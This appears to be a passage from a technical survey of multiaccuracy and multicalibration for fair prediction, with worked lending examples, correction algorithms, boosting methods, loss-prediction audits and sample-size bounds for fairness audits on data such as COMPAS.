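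They tested both versions on two datasets. One task was to forecast, for each hour of 2011, whether demand on a US electricity utility would exceed 150 megawatts, with groups defined by temperature. The other used COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, with groups defined by race. Without the accuracy goal, the corrected forecasts were less accurate than the base forecasts on both datasets. With the goal added, the electricity forecasts were consistently at least as accurate as the base forecasts, and bias stayed close to zero in every two-week window. On the COMPAS data, adding the goal made the bias slightly worse but greatly reduced the loss of accuracy.

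Short windows matter because errors can also cancel over time. If every outcome is 1 in the first half of a period and 0 in the second, a constant forecast of 1/2 has no bias over the whole period, but it is too low by 1/2 in the first half and too high by 1/2 in the second. The accuracy goal covers everyone together, so gains in other groups can still hide a loss of accuracy in one group.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

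All these guarantees are based on comparing predictions with recorded outcomes, so the residuals do not show any past discrimination in the records. Suppose 70 of the 100 members of S repay, but the lender's staff record 20 of them as defaulting because they treat late payments from S more harshly. The records then show 50 repayments. A predictor that gives S a score of 0.50 passes the audit, although its score is 0.20 too low. One that gives the correct score of 0.70 fails at α = 0.01, and the loop makes it less accurate by lowering its scores for S to about 0.60.

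Records can also be wrong for ordinary reasons. Kaur and colleagues dropped every defendant screened after April 1, 2014 from the COMPAS data because earlier work had found a processing error in the rule for including people who reoffended. Kim and colleagues corrected mistaken sex and race labels in LFW+a before using it. A person can correct mislabeled photographs by looking at them, but nobody can tell from a loan file whether a recorded default was actually a late payment.

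Suppose the true outcomes follow a rule in the test class exactly, a fraction η of the records is false, and a decision-maker says "yes" to each person with a probability equal to the score. Blanc proves that these decisions then differ from the true outcomes for at most a fraction η + α of people. But this limit, too, applies to the population as a whole. With 20 false records among 1,000 applicants and α = 0.01, the limit is 3 percent, or 30 applicants. If all 30 are in S, the decisions are wrong for 30 percent of its members.

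*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) looks for biased labels by examining where a model disagrees with the human annotations it learned from. In tests with artificially biased labels, these disagreements showed which group had the most label errors and the direction of those errors. The method is less sensitive when the model has learned the systematic errors, because it then agrees with the biased labels. A small set of carefully checked labels gives more direct evidence, and a residual audit can also use such a set.

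Better records would not settle every objection, because accurate outcomes can result from injustice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a community whose members have lower salaries because of historical discrimination, and so may really be less likely to repay loans. They describe such "unfair" data as the most important matter their approach does not address. They aim to prevent a different harm, which arises when an algorithm learns from the data carelessly or maliciously and introduces biases that the data do not support. The lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low score causes this harm even if its records are perfect.

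Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also argue that following the data is sometimes the fair choice. Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that predicts genetic risks should look for differences in risk within each population rather than rely on ancestry alone, but it should not lower its estimates for Ashkenazi customers to equalize error rates between groups. Where past discrimination justifies preferential treatment, they suggest first making the predictions accurate for every identifiable subgroup and then applying a separate corrective step. They leave combining the two steps to future research.

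## Stricter audits that check each predicted score

As with the self-employed applicants earlier, errors within a group can cancel out even when the auditor can identify the group exactly. Suppose the lender buys a new predictor that gives 50 members of S a score of 0.30 and the other 50 a score of 0.70. The average score is 0.50 and half of S repay, so a multiaccuracy audit of S finds no bias. But 40 percent of the members who scored 0.30 repay, as do 60 percent of those who scored 0.70, so the predictor is 0.10 too low for the first 50 and 0.10 too high for the rest.

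| Score | Members of S | Repay | Others | Repay | Share of everyone who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 50 | 20 (40%) | 300 | 85 (28%) | 30% |
| 0.40 | 0 | | 500 | 200 (40%) | 40% |
| 0.70 | 50 | 30 (60%) | 100 | 75 (75%) | 70% |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 900 | 360 (40%) | 41% |

These errors affect decisions. A lender who approves everyone with a score of 0.70 expects 30 percent of them to default, but 40 percent of those in S will. Members of S with a score of 0.30 are as likely to repay as outsiders with a score of 0.40, yet they rank lower. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an extreme case, in which everyone in a group has a 50 percent chance of the outcome, but the predictor gives half of them a score of 1 and the other half 0.

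### Three conditions

A predictor is calibrated if, among the people with any given score v, a fraction close to v has the outcome. The lender's new predictor is perfectly calibrated, as the last column shows. It is also right on average both in S and outside it, so it satisfies *calibrated multiaccuracy*, which combines multiaccuracy with calibration over the whole population. It still makes errors in S at individual scores, but these cancel against the opposite errors for applicants outside S with the same scores.

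*Multicalibration* rules this out by requiring calibration within every identifiable subgroup. One formula covers all the conditions if the tests may use a person's score as well as their file:

E[c(x, f(x)) (f(x) − y)] ≤ α for every c in C.

Multicalibration needs tests that use both the file and the score. Tests that use only the file give multiaccuracy, while tests that use only the score give calibration. For the lender, a test that is +1 for members of S with a score of 0.70, −1 for members of S with a score of 0.30, and 0 for everyone else gives 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.01.

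Hébert-Johnson and colleagues divide each group into cells of people with similar scores and require the average error within a cell to be at most α, whatever the cell's share of the population. If the tolerance applied instead to the product of error and share, a predictor could pass the audit by spreading people over so many scores that each cell's product was close to zero. The audit may still ignore cells that together hold at most a fraction α of the group, because a handful of people is too few to estimate an average.

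### Correcting one cell at a time

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues works through these cells:

1. Give everyone a starting score. They use 1/2, but an existing predictor also works.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width λ. For each group in the class and each interval, form the cell of group members whose current score lies in that interval. Skip cells with less than a fraction αλ of the group.
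3. Estimate the average outcome in the cell and compare it with the average score.
4. If the two differ by too much, add the difference to the score of everyone in the cell, and move any result outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no cell needs a correction, then give everyone in the same interval that interval's average score.

With α = 0.04, λ = 0.1 and two groups, S and everyone else, the lender needs three corrections. In S, scores of 0.70 fall to 0.60 and scores of 0.30 rise to 0.40. Outside S, scores of 0.70 rise to 0.75. The 300 people outside S with a score of 0.30 need no correction, because their gap is less than 0.02, which is within the tolerance.

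The first correction temporarily breaks calibration in the population. After it changes the scores of the members of S, 75 percent of the people still scored 0.70 repay. Each correction can move people between cells, so the algorithm has to form the cells again as it goes.

### Why the corrections end

The proof follows the average squared distance between the scores and each person's true probability of the outcome. Nobody can observe this distance, but it appears only in the proof. Take a cell with a share m of the population, where the true average exceeds the average score by ν, and raise all its scores by s. The squared distance falls by

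m(2νs − s²).

An exact correction, s = ν, lowers the distance by mν². For example, correcting the members of S with a score of 0.70 lowers it by 0.05 × 0.10² = 0.0005. If the estimate is off by e, the drop is m(ν² − e²). As in the earlier squared-error proof, moving a score back into range does not increase the distance.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow estimates to be off by up to α/4 and correct a cell only if its true gap is at least α/2. Each correction then lowers the distance by at least 3α²m/16. The smallest cell the algorithm considers has m = αλγ, where γ is the share of the smallest group. The distance cannot fall below zero, so the number of corrections is at most on the order of

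1/(α³λγ),

or 1/(α⁴γ) if the intervals have width α. The corresponding algorithm for group averages, without cells, needs on the order of 1/(α²γ). (The tolerance here limits the bias within a group rather than its product with the group's share.) With α, λ and γ all equal to 0.1 and a starting score of 1/2, the limits are about 133,000 corrections with cells and 1,300 without. The factor of 100 arises because the smallest cell holds only a hundredth of its group.

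Each correction also lowers the predictions' squared error, which equals the squared distance plus a constant that measures how unpredictable the outcomes are. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this to show that multicalibration does little harm to accuracy. The multicalibrated predictor's squared error is always less than 6α above that of the best model in any chosen collection, and if the corrections change a model's scores a lot, they make it more accurate. These results concern accuracy over the whole population, so they do not guarantee fewer mistakes in every group.

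### Using the score as a feature

The cell algorithm needs a list of groups and a chosen interval width. Narrow intervals leave few people in each cell, and wide ones hide errors that cancel within them.

*MCGrad* describes software that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. Its training uses neither the list nor the intervals. Instead, it gives the current prediction to gradient-boosted trees as one more feature. A tree can then split on whether the score is above 0.65 and whether the applicant belongs to S, which isolates the 50 members whose scores are too high. The user names only the features that may define groups, and the software searches for combinations of features and scores where the predictions are too high or too low.

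One round of boosting is not always enough, because the corrections produce new scores. If the trees fit perfectly, the new scores satisfy

E[h(x, old score) × (new score − y)] = 0

for every tree h. Multicalibration requires the new score in both places. The software therefore runs another round with the new score as the feature, and continues in this way.

A small example shows what a second round can fix. Suppose two yes-or-no features divide applicants into four equal groups, all with an old score of 0.50, and each tree can split only once. A sum of these trees can adjust the score for each feature separately, but it can't make an extra adjustment for a particular combination of the two.

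| Answers to the two questions | Share who repay | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, no | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| One yes, one no (two groups) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Yes, yes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

After the first round (fitted here by least squares), the average error is zero for each answer to each question, but every score is off by 0.05. In the second round, the trees can split on the scores 0.25, 0.55 and 0.85 and correct each one.

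Giving the trees the score as an input lets them overfit in a new way. A tree can separate the people with the lowest scores, find that none of them had the outcome, and push their scores toward zero. But if 20 people each have a 2 percent chance of the outcome, there is a 67 percent chance that none of them has it. The software therefore requires a minimum total of f(x)(1 − f(x)) in each branch, because a minimum number of people does not prevent this error. The total is 5 for 20 people with a score of 0.50, but only 0.4 for 20 people with a score of 0.02.

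After each round, the software also multiplies the log-odds by a constant, usually slightly above 1. This helps because gradient boosting takes small steps and tends to stop short of the best fit, and trees would need many more splits to stretch all the scores evenly.

The squared-error loop of Globus-Harris and Livni Navon also gives the learner the current score. It ends when the error falls by less than a set amount, d − τ, where τ is the most by which the learner can miss the best available update. It therefore accepts at most 1/(d − τ) updates.

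The final predictor's guarantee depends on which updates the learner can express. If the learner can only add multiples of a test b(x) to everyone's score, the predictor is guaranteed only to be multiaccurate. If it can also restrict the change to people in one score interval, the predictor is multicalibrated. If it can restrict the change by both the score and the value of b(x), the predictor satisfies level-set multicalibration, a stricter condition that also requires the scores to be right among people with similar values of b(x).

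A more expressive learner can also need far fewer updates. Suppose the tests have a mean square of at most 1 and the target for the total multicalibration error is 0.1. With 20 intervals and τ = 0, a learner that changes one interval at a time needs such a small d that the bound is 160,000 updates. The bound is 400 for a learner that can raise scores in some intervals and lower them in others in a single update, but the search in each round is harder.

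Globus-Harris and Livni Navon round the scores to intervals only once, after the last update, so a developer can choose the intervals after training. They prove that this rounding is necessary in general. Without it, each person might have a slightly different score, so the average outcome at each score would be one person's outcome.

### How fast boosting converges

Standard results on gradient boosting do not cover this kind of loop, because one of the features changes in every round. Haimovich and colleagues study how much the predictions change between rounds. If a round hardly changes them, the trees found almost nothing to correct, so the predictions were already close to multicalibrated on the training data.

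They prove that over T rounds the smallest change falls at least as fast as 1/√T. Each round lowers the training loss by at least a constant times the squared size of the change. The loss can fall only by a limited amount, so the squared changes of all T rounds add up to a limited total. The smallest of them is at most that total divided by T, and taking the square root gives the rate. Halving the guaranteed change therefore takes four times as many rounds. The guarantee covers the round with the smallest change, which may not be the last. Because boosting within a round only approximately minimizes the loss, the guaranteed multicalibration error cannot fall below a floor set by that approximation.

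Under stronger conditions, convergence is linear, meaning each change is at most a fixed fraction of the one before. Haimovich and colleagues prove linear convergence for squared error when a small change in the predictions causes only a small change in what the sum of trees can express. Smooth models can satisfy this condition, but ordinary decision trees don't, because a person whose score moves from 0.499 to 0.501 can end up in a different branch.

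In experiments with ordinary trees on five datasets, the changes nevertheless shrank at a roughly constant rate for much of the 20 rounds, though they leveled off on two. Haimovich and colleagues suggest that a sum of many trees behaves almost like a smooth model.

Convergence on the training data is weak evidence of how well the corrections will work on new cases. On some datasets, the held-out multicalibration error rose again after an early low point, by up to about a third on the smaller ones. The accompanying theory suggests that the useful number of rounds grows only as the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as much data justifies twice as many rounds. A variant that shrank the predictions slightly in the early rounds took longer to reach its lowest error, which was no lower than without the shrinking. A developer therefore has to use held-out data to choose when to stop.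 If the first round increases the held-out loss, the software in *MCGrad* returns the original model unchanged.

### Which tests the final predictor passes

The audit class contains the functions that the auditor can return in one round, but the loop adds many of them together. Earlier analyses either assumed that the final predictor is calibrated for exactly the audit class or didn't specify the class for which it is calibrated. The residual at the loop's limit is uncorrelated with every sum of corrections, so Ye and Li take that class to be all such sums and the functions that these sums can approximate.

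If the auditor can already fit a separate amount for every group on a fixed list at once, adding corrections yields nothing new. So if the list contains only women, men, black applicants and white applicants, the checkerboard errors described earlier remain no matter how long the loop runs.

When the auditor fits trees, the class of possible corrections grows as the loop adds more trees. A tree with one split on income divides applicants into two ranges, and a sum of k such trees can distinguish k + 1 ranges. If the auditor can also use the current score, the sums include corrections for particular score ranges, which turns multiaccuracy into multicalibration.

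In practice, the loop stops early, and its guarantee then covers only tests of limited size. Ye and Li show that after a stop at tolerance α, the correlation is at most a constant times α times the test's root-mean-square size. The test for a group that makes up a share γ of the population has size √γ, so the bias within the group is at most a constant times α/√γ. Balakrishnan and colleagues build the same square-root dependence into their definition of multiaccuracy.

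### What each condition guarantees about decisions

Casacuberta and colleagues compare the three conditions by how well the scores work as decisions when some test in the class is a good predictor by itself. They measure the test by its correlation a with the outcomes. For a yes-or-no test, a is the share of people it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, so a test that is right for 80 percent of people has a = 0.6.

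They prove that a multiaccurate predictor's scores have a correlation of at least 2a − 1 with the outcomes. A lender obtains this correlation by approving each applicant with a probability equal to their score. With a = 0.6, the guaranteed correlation is 0.2, which means 60 percent of the decisions are right.

The reason is easiest to see when every score is 0 or 1. Suppose the test is wrong for a share e of people. Under multiaccuracy, the scores correlate with the test exactly as the outcomes do, so they also disagree with the test for a share e. The scores and outcomes therefore disagree for at most 2e of people, and their correlation is at least 1 − 4e, or 2a − 1.

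The introduction to their paper states the same guarantee for scores rounded at 1/2, but rounding can do worse. Take 200 applicants, half of them with a steady job:

| Steady job | Score | Applicants | Repay | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 68 | 48 | 71% |
| Yes | 0.375 | 32 | 32 | 100% |
| No | 0.625 | 32 | 0 | 0% |
| No | 0 | 68 | 20 | 29% |

The average score is 0.80 for applicants with a job and 0.20 for those without, equal to their repayment rates. The predictor is therefore multiaccurate for tests based on the job field, and that field alone predicts 80 percent of outcomes correctly. Approving applicants with probability equal to their score gives 60 percent correct decisions, as the theorem guarantees, but rounding the scores gives only 48 percent.

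A similar count bounds the error after rounding. Where a rounded score disagrees with the test, the original score adds nothing positive to its correlation with the test, so the rounded score and the test can disagree for at most a share 1 − a = 2e of people. Including the test's own errors, the rounded scores are wrong for at most a share 3e of people.

Calibration removes this loss. If the lender replaces each score in the table with the repayment rate of the applicants who received it, the scores become 0.71, 1, 0 and 0.29. The average scores for people with and without a job stay the same, and the rounded scores are right for 80 percent of applicants, the same share as the job field.

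In general, Casacuberta and colleagues prove that rounding a predictor that is both multiaccurate and calibrated gives a correlation of at least a, in two steps:

1. Among people with a calibrated score v, rounding is right for a fraction v or 1 − v, whichever is larger. The correlation of the rounded scores with the outcomes is therefore the average of |2f(x) − 1|.
2. By multiaccuracy, the average of c(x)(2f(x) − 1) equals a. The test c is never larger than 1 in size, so the average of |2f(x) − 1| is at least a.

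If both conditions hold only within a tolerance α, the guarantee falls by at most 4α. Calibration alone is not enough, because a score of 0.50 for everyone is calibrated whenever half the population repays.

Recalibrating once is not always enough either. In the earlier example, where a model uses the guarantor field backwards, half the applicants repay at each score, so recalibration gives everyone 0.50. The scores are then no longer multiaccurate, and an audit can find the error using the job field. A lender can alternate between recalibrating and correcting for multiaccuracy, and the process ends because both steps lower the squared error.

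The next table compares the guarantees, ignoring tolerances, when a yes-or-no test is wrong for a share e of people. It also gives the order of the number of searches through the class, assuming each search returns a function whose correlation is about as large as the tolerance α.

| Condition | How the lender decides | Share of wrong decisions, at most | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | Rounding | 3e | 1/α² |
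| Multiaccuracy | Probability equal to the score | 2e | 1/α² |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Rounding | e | 1/α² |
| Multicalibration | Rounding | e | 1/α⁶ |

With α = 0.1, that is on the order of 100 searches for the first two conditions and a million for multicalibration. The extra searches ensure accuracy in cells with few people. Casacuberta and colleagues therefore recommend calibrated multiaccuracy, which needs less computation, when it is sufficient. They note that a developer can achieve it with standard software for regression and calibration.

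Multicalibrated scores support decisions nearly as good as those of any function in the class, for every convex loss that does not change too abruptly. One lender might mainly fear defaults and another turning away good customers, and each could apply its own rule to the same scores. Calibrated multiaccuracy guarantees this only for a narrower family of losses. It also leaves errors like those in S, which matter to anyone who wants a score of 0.70 to mean the same thing in every group.

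Calibration also strengthens a result in complexity theory. Trevisan and colleagues used their simulator to prove a version of the hardcore lemma. The lemma states that if every program of a certain size gets a function wrong on at least a share δ of inputs, then smaller programs do hardly better than guessing on some substantial part of the inputs. Multiaccuracy guarantees a part of size δ. By adding calibration and reweighting the multiaccuracy condition, Casacuberta and colleagues raise this to 2δ, the largest size possible, using the same order of magnitude of searches.

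### Auditing by predicting the loss

An auditor can also look for multicalibration failures by predicting a model's loss. A score of f(x) implies an expected squared error of f(x)(1 − f(x)). For example, if 70 percent of the people with a score of 0.70 have the outcome, their average squared error is 0.70 × 0.30² + 0.30 × 0.70² = 0.21. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) examines when a second model can predict the loss better than the estimate implied by the score.

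A second model that uses membership in S can predict the loss of the lender's new predictor more accurately than the built-in estimate does. The built-in estimate is 0.21 at scores of both 0.30 and 0.70, but the actual average loss in S is 0.25 at both, because outcomes there are less certain than the scores imply.

The link to multicalibration follows from an identity. For squared error,

actual loss − built-in estimate = (y − f(x)) × (1 − 2f(x)).

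The second factor depends only on the score. If the second model can predict the left side from a person's file and score, it has found a pattern in the residuals. Gollakota and colleagues measure the second model's advantage by how much it lowers the mean squared error of the loss predictions. They prove that an advantage of A yields a test that the original predictor fails by at least A/2. Conversely, if the original predictor fails a test by β after weighting by the second factor, that test yields a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². The same theorem holds for other standard losses, with a different second factor.

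The second model's inputs determine which failure it reveals. If it is given only the score, an advantage means that the predictor is miscalibrated in the population. If it is also given the file, an advantage means that multicalibration fails. A hospital auditing an X-ray model might add doctors' notes that the developer never had, and could then find errors that no test on the X-rays alone would reveal.

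This method avoids Slice Finder's problem with unpredictable groups. If such a group's scores are correct, the built-in estimate is as high as the actual loss, and the second model gains nothing.

The method has a blind spot at a score of 0.50, where the squared error is 0.25 whether or not the person has the outcome. A predictor that gives everyone 0.50 therefore estimates its loss perfectly, even if 90 percent of people have the outcome. Gollakota and colleagues suggest running the audit with several losses whose blind spots lie at different scores.

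They tested the connection on two public datasets, one on credit card defaults with 13 subgroups and one on bank marketing with 15. The subgroups were defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. They trained six kinds of original model and four kinds of loss predictor, and measured each original model's calibration error in its worst subgroup. The loss predictor's advantage tended to be greater when this error was larger, for all four kinds of loss predictor.

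The pattern also held within models. For the poorly calibrated models (naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees), a neural network predicted the loss with a greater advantage in subgroups with larger calibration errors. For the well-calibrated models (logistic regression, random forests and neural networks), it had almost no advantage in predicting the loss in any subgroup. The theorem implies some such relationship, but it does not guarantee that ordinary regression methods will find the pattern in a finite sample, as they did on these two datasets.

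## How much labeled data the audit needs

The limits on the number of rounds assume that each audit estimates its averages accurately. A lender knows the outcomes of only a sample of applicants, and in a small sample chance variation can look like bias. The number of examples needed to tell the two apart depends on the size of the group, the size of the bias and the number of groups the auditor searches.

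### One group chosen in advance

If a group makes up 2 percent of applicants and its scores are 0.10 too low, a test that is −1 on the group and 0 elsewhere scores 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. The lender therefore needs a tolerance of about α = 0.002 to detect the bias. Estimating an average of numbers between −1 and 1 to within α generally takes on the order of 1/α² examples, which is 250,000 here.

That rule allows for a test that is far from zero for every applicant. This test is zero for 98 percent of applicants, so its average varies much less from sample to sample. The variance of the product of test and residual is at most the group's share γ, which lowers the requirement to γ/α², or 5,000 examples, about 100 of them from the group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues get the same reduction in their bound, where the number of examples grows with 1/γ instead of 1/γ².

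Both counts leave out constants, and 100 members is close to the minimum. If half the members repay and all have the same score, the average residual of 100 members has a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05, so a bias of 0.10 is two standard errors from zero. But a lender who flags only estimates beyond two standard errors will miss this bias half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below 0.10 as above it. To catch it nine times out of ten, with a 5 percent chance of flagging an unbiased group, the lender needs about 214 members, or 10,700 applicants.

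If the lender already knows which group to check, it can avoid collecting most of those labels. Files are easy to get, but learning an outcome means granting a loan and waiting. The lender can use the files to pick 214 members of the group and collect outcomes only for them. An auditor who has to discover the group can't do this.

### Searching a whole class

An auditor that checks 1,000 unbiased groups, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm for each, will flag about 50 of them. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5 percent, the lender has to divide the 5 percent among all the groups, which raises the threshold for flagging each one. The table shows how much data the audit then needs to catch the same bias of 0.10 nine times out of ten.

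| Groups searched | Threshold in standard errors | Members needed | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 214 | 10,700 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 669 | 33,450 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 1,092 | 54,600 |

The amount of labeled data needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups, because large deviations quickly become very rare as the sample grows. Searching a million groups therefore takes only about five times as much data as checking one.

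Some classes, such as all linear formulas, contain infinitely many tests. Kim and colleagues therefore replace the logarithm with a dimension, d(C). They define it so that on the order of

(d(C) + log(1/δ)) / α²

examples bring the sample average of every test in the class within α of its population average, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a finite class, log|C| will do, where |C| is the number of tests. For yes-or-no tests, it can be the VC dimension, which is the largest number of people that the tests can divide in every possible way. For tests with values in between, the proof picks a finite set of tests such that every test in the class is close to one of them. If the averages are accurate for the chosen tests, they are nearly accurate for all the others, and the logarithm of the number chosen serves as the dimension.

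Kim and colleagues use a new batch of labeled data in each of T rounds, so they need on the order of T × (d(C) + log(1/δ)) / α² labeled examples in total. With the lender's list of four tests, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 44,000 applicants per audit, or 307,000 for the seven audits in the running example. The limit on T also grows with 1/α², so the bound on the total grows with 1/α⁴. Kim and colleagues describe the bound as generic and did not try to tighten it.

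The experiments used far less data, ranging from 855 portraits to 4,000 people for the simulated disease. Audit sets of this size can reveal large biases in large groups. Darker-skinned women make up about 21 percent of the portraits, or about 183 people, so the standard error of their average residual is at most 0.04. A subgroup of women that made up 2 percent of the portraits would have only 17 people and a standard error of up to 0.12.

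### How reusing the audit set creates false subgroups

Dividing the 3,017 people in the income audit among its 50 rounds would leave 60 per round, fewer than two for each end group of a depth-5 tree. A developer with so few labels will want to use the same examples in every round. This is safe if the tests are fixed in advance and the sample is large enough for all of them. The average of a test times the residual splits into two parts:

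E[c(x)f(x)] − E[c(x)y].

The first part does not involve outcomes, so the lender can compute it from any number of unlabeled files. The second part does not involve the predictor, so it stays the same when the scores change. A sample that estimates the second part accurately for every test on the list can therefore be reused in every round. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this reasoning to prove a sample-size bound for multiaccuracy that is not multiplied by the number of rounds.

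The danger arises when earlier answers determine later tests. Suppose the lender's files contain 100 yes-or-no fields filled in by coin flips. Everyone has a 50 percent chance of repaying and the correct score of 0.50, and the audit set has 1,000 people. If a test is +1 for yes and −1 for no, the true average of the test times the score's error is zero. In the sample, that average differs from zero by about 0.013 on average, by chance alone, and about half the fields exceed a tolerance of 0.01.

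The fields can also be combined by majority vote, which predicts repayment if most of an applicant's answers are ones that went together with repayment in the audit set. This vote is right for about 60 percent of the people in the audit set, but for only half of new applicants. As a test, it scores about 0.10 on the audit set, which looks overwhelming next to 0.016, the standard error of a test chosen in advance.

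A correction loop adds its corrections together, so it can build this vote one field at a time. Each correction slightly raises the scores of people who happened to repay. If the auditor can also use the current score, a single split at 0.50 then picks out an apparent subgroup that repays more often than predicted, and the next correction raises that subgroup's scores further. The loop's last audit finds nothing because the scores now fit chance patterns in the sample.

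Multicalibration always involves this problem, because each correction moves people into cells that were on nobody's list at the start.

### Fresh data, noise, early stopping and a final test

Fresh data for every correction removes the problem but is very expensive. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues compare it with their own remedy for multicalibration, which is to add noise. Take a tolerance of 0.1 within cells, score intervals of width 0.1 and groups of at least a tenth of the population. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of examples is

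- 100,000 if all the questions were fixed in advance;
- 10 billion with a fresh sample for each correction;
- 10 million with one sample and added noise.

The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means that changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. The corrections therefore cannot depend much on which particular people are in the sample, so what holds in the sample must also nearly hold in the population.

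To use as little noise as possible, the algorithm submits a cell's average score as a guess at its average outcome. If the guess is close to the average outcome in the sample, the reply says only that it is close enough. Otherwise, the reply is the average outcome plus noise. Learning that a guess is close enough reveals very little about the sample, so the algorithm can check a huge number of cells, and the amount of labeled data it needs depends mainly on the number of corrections.

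Ten million labels is still more than most lenders have, so in practice developers stop the loop when the loss on held-out data stops falling. In the coin-flip example, that loss would tend to rise from the first correction, so a developer who watched it would keep the original scores. But using the held-out data to choose a round makes them less reliable for measuring that round's loss. The best of 50 rounds scores well partly by chance, so its held-out loss will be lower than its loss on new data.

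A final test therefore needs examples that were not used for fitting, correcting or deciding when to stop. The predictor is fixed by then, so the sample sizes in the table above apply to the groups the lender wants to check. Each set of examples can be used for only one final test, so if the predictor fails and the lender uses them to correct it, the next final test needs new examples.

### Limiting false findings across many groups

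A final test of many groups should also limit how many of its findings are due to chance. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, treat this as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once. They distinguish flagging groups for which a model performs worse than a set tolerance allows from certifying groups for which it performs well enough. When certifying groups, they limit the chance that even one certificate is wrong. Wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying one, so for flags they instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false.

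To flag groups, the audit computes a p-value for each one, which is roughly the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were exactly at the tolerance. It estimates random variation by redrawing the audit set from itself many times. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 32 groups and a false discovery rate of 10 percent, it compares the smallest with 0.10/32, or about 0.003, the second with twice that, and so on up to 0.10. It flags the group with the last p-value below its own limit, along with all the groups before it. Limiting the chance of even one false flag to 10 percent, by dividing that 10 percent equally among the groups, would hold every group to 0.003.

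If the class is infinite, Cherian and Candès suggest fitting a regression tree on half of the audit set and testing its leaves on the other half. This suits a residual audit well. Their proof covers groups that do not overlap, such as the leaves of one tree. It also covers overlapping groups if the performance measure is binary, such as whether a classification is wrong. Residuals are not binary, so for overlapping groups a lender would have to rely on Cherian and Candès's expectation that the method works more widely.

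One audit covered 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS and searched for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among African-American defendants, it traced the disparity to the younger ones.

The guarantees hold only in large samples. In one simulation with a nominal error rate of 10 percent, at least one certificate was wrong in 17 percent of trials with 400 cases and in 9.5 percent of trials with 1,600. Flagging was more conservative in tests on census income data, where the share of false flags stayed well below 10 percent at every sample size from 100 to 3,200.

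*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) provides two tests. The first certifies violations while keeping false accusations rare, and gives a lower confidence bound on the disparity. For the lender's group S, 100 members with an average residual of −0.20 and a standard error of 0.05 give a 95 percent lower bound of about 0.12 on the size of the bias, by the usual normal approximation. That certifies a violation if the tolerance within the group is 0.10. If the tolerance is 0.15, the data show that the scores are biased but not that the bias exceeds the tolerance. The second test is for early warning. It misses fewer violations but allows more false alarms near the tolerance, which would suit a lender deciding where to collect more data.

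### The rates established in 2026

Several papers worked out how fast the amount of labeled data must grow as the permitted error ε shrinks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that multicalibration takes on the order of 1/ε³ examples, and that no method can do better in general. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, reached this rate with a deterministic predictor, which always gives the same file the same score. Earlier methods with the best rates produced randomized predictors, which draw each score at random. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, settled the rates for calibrated multiaccuracy. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, studied learners that cannot list the tests and can only call an optimization routine that returns the test that best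 fits a set of weighted examples.

In the table, |C| is the number of tests in the class and d is its VC dimension. For multiaccuracy, ε is the tolerance α. For calibration, ε is the average size of the bias across scores, weighted by how many people have each score. Multicalibration applies the same measure within groups. The last column assumes ε = 0.01, a million tests and, where d appears, d = 10. The rates omit constants and some logarithmic factors, so the last column is useful only for comparing rows.

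| Goal | Examples needed, in order of magnitude | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | log\|C\|/ε² | 140,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized predictor | log\|C\|/ε² + 1/ε^(5/2) | 240,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic predictor | log\|C\|/ε² + (log\|C\|)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) | 660,000 |
| Multicalibration | log\|C\|/ε² + 1/ε³ | 1.1 million |
| Multicalibration through an optimization routine | d/ε³ | 10 million |
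| Multicalibration by earlier boosting methods | 1/ε⁷ or worse | 100 trillion |

The stricter conditions need more labeled examples because they require the predictor to get more separate scores right. Suppose the predictor uses K equally common scores and the lender has n examples. Each score then has n/K examples, so its estimated average outcome is off by about √(K/n). Reducing this error to ε takes about K/ε² examples.

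A predictor can be calibrated with a single score, the overall repayment rate, but multicalibration can require about 1/ε scores. In the hard case of *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, the chance of the outcome rises in about 1/ε small steps, and the groups are arranged so that a predictor that merges the steps fails in at least one group. At about 1/ε² examples per score, that takes about 1/ε³ examples in total. The requirement cannot grow this fast with a small, fixed number of groups. For example, five yes-or-no groups divide the population into at most 32 cells, and giving each cell its average outcome takes only on the order of 1/ε² examples.

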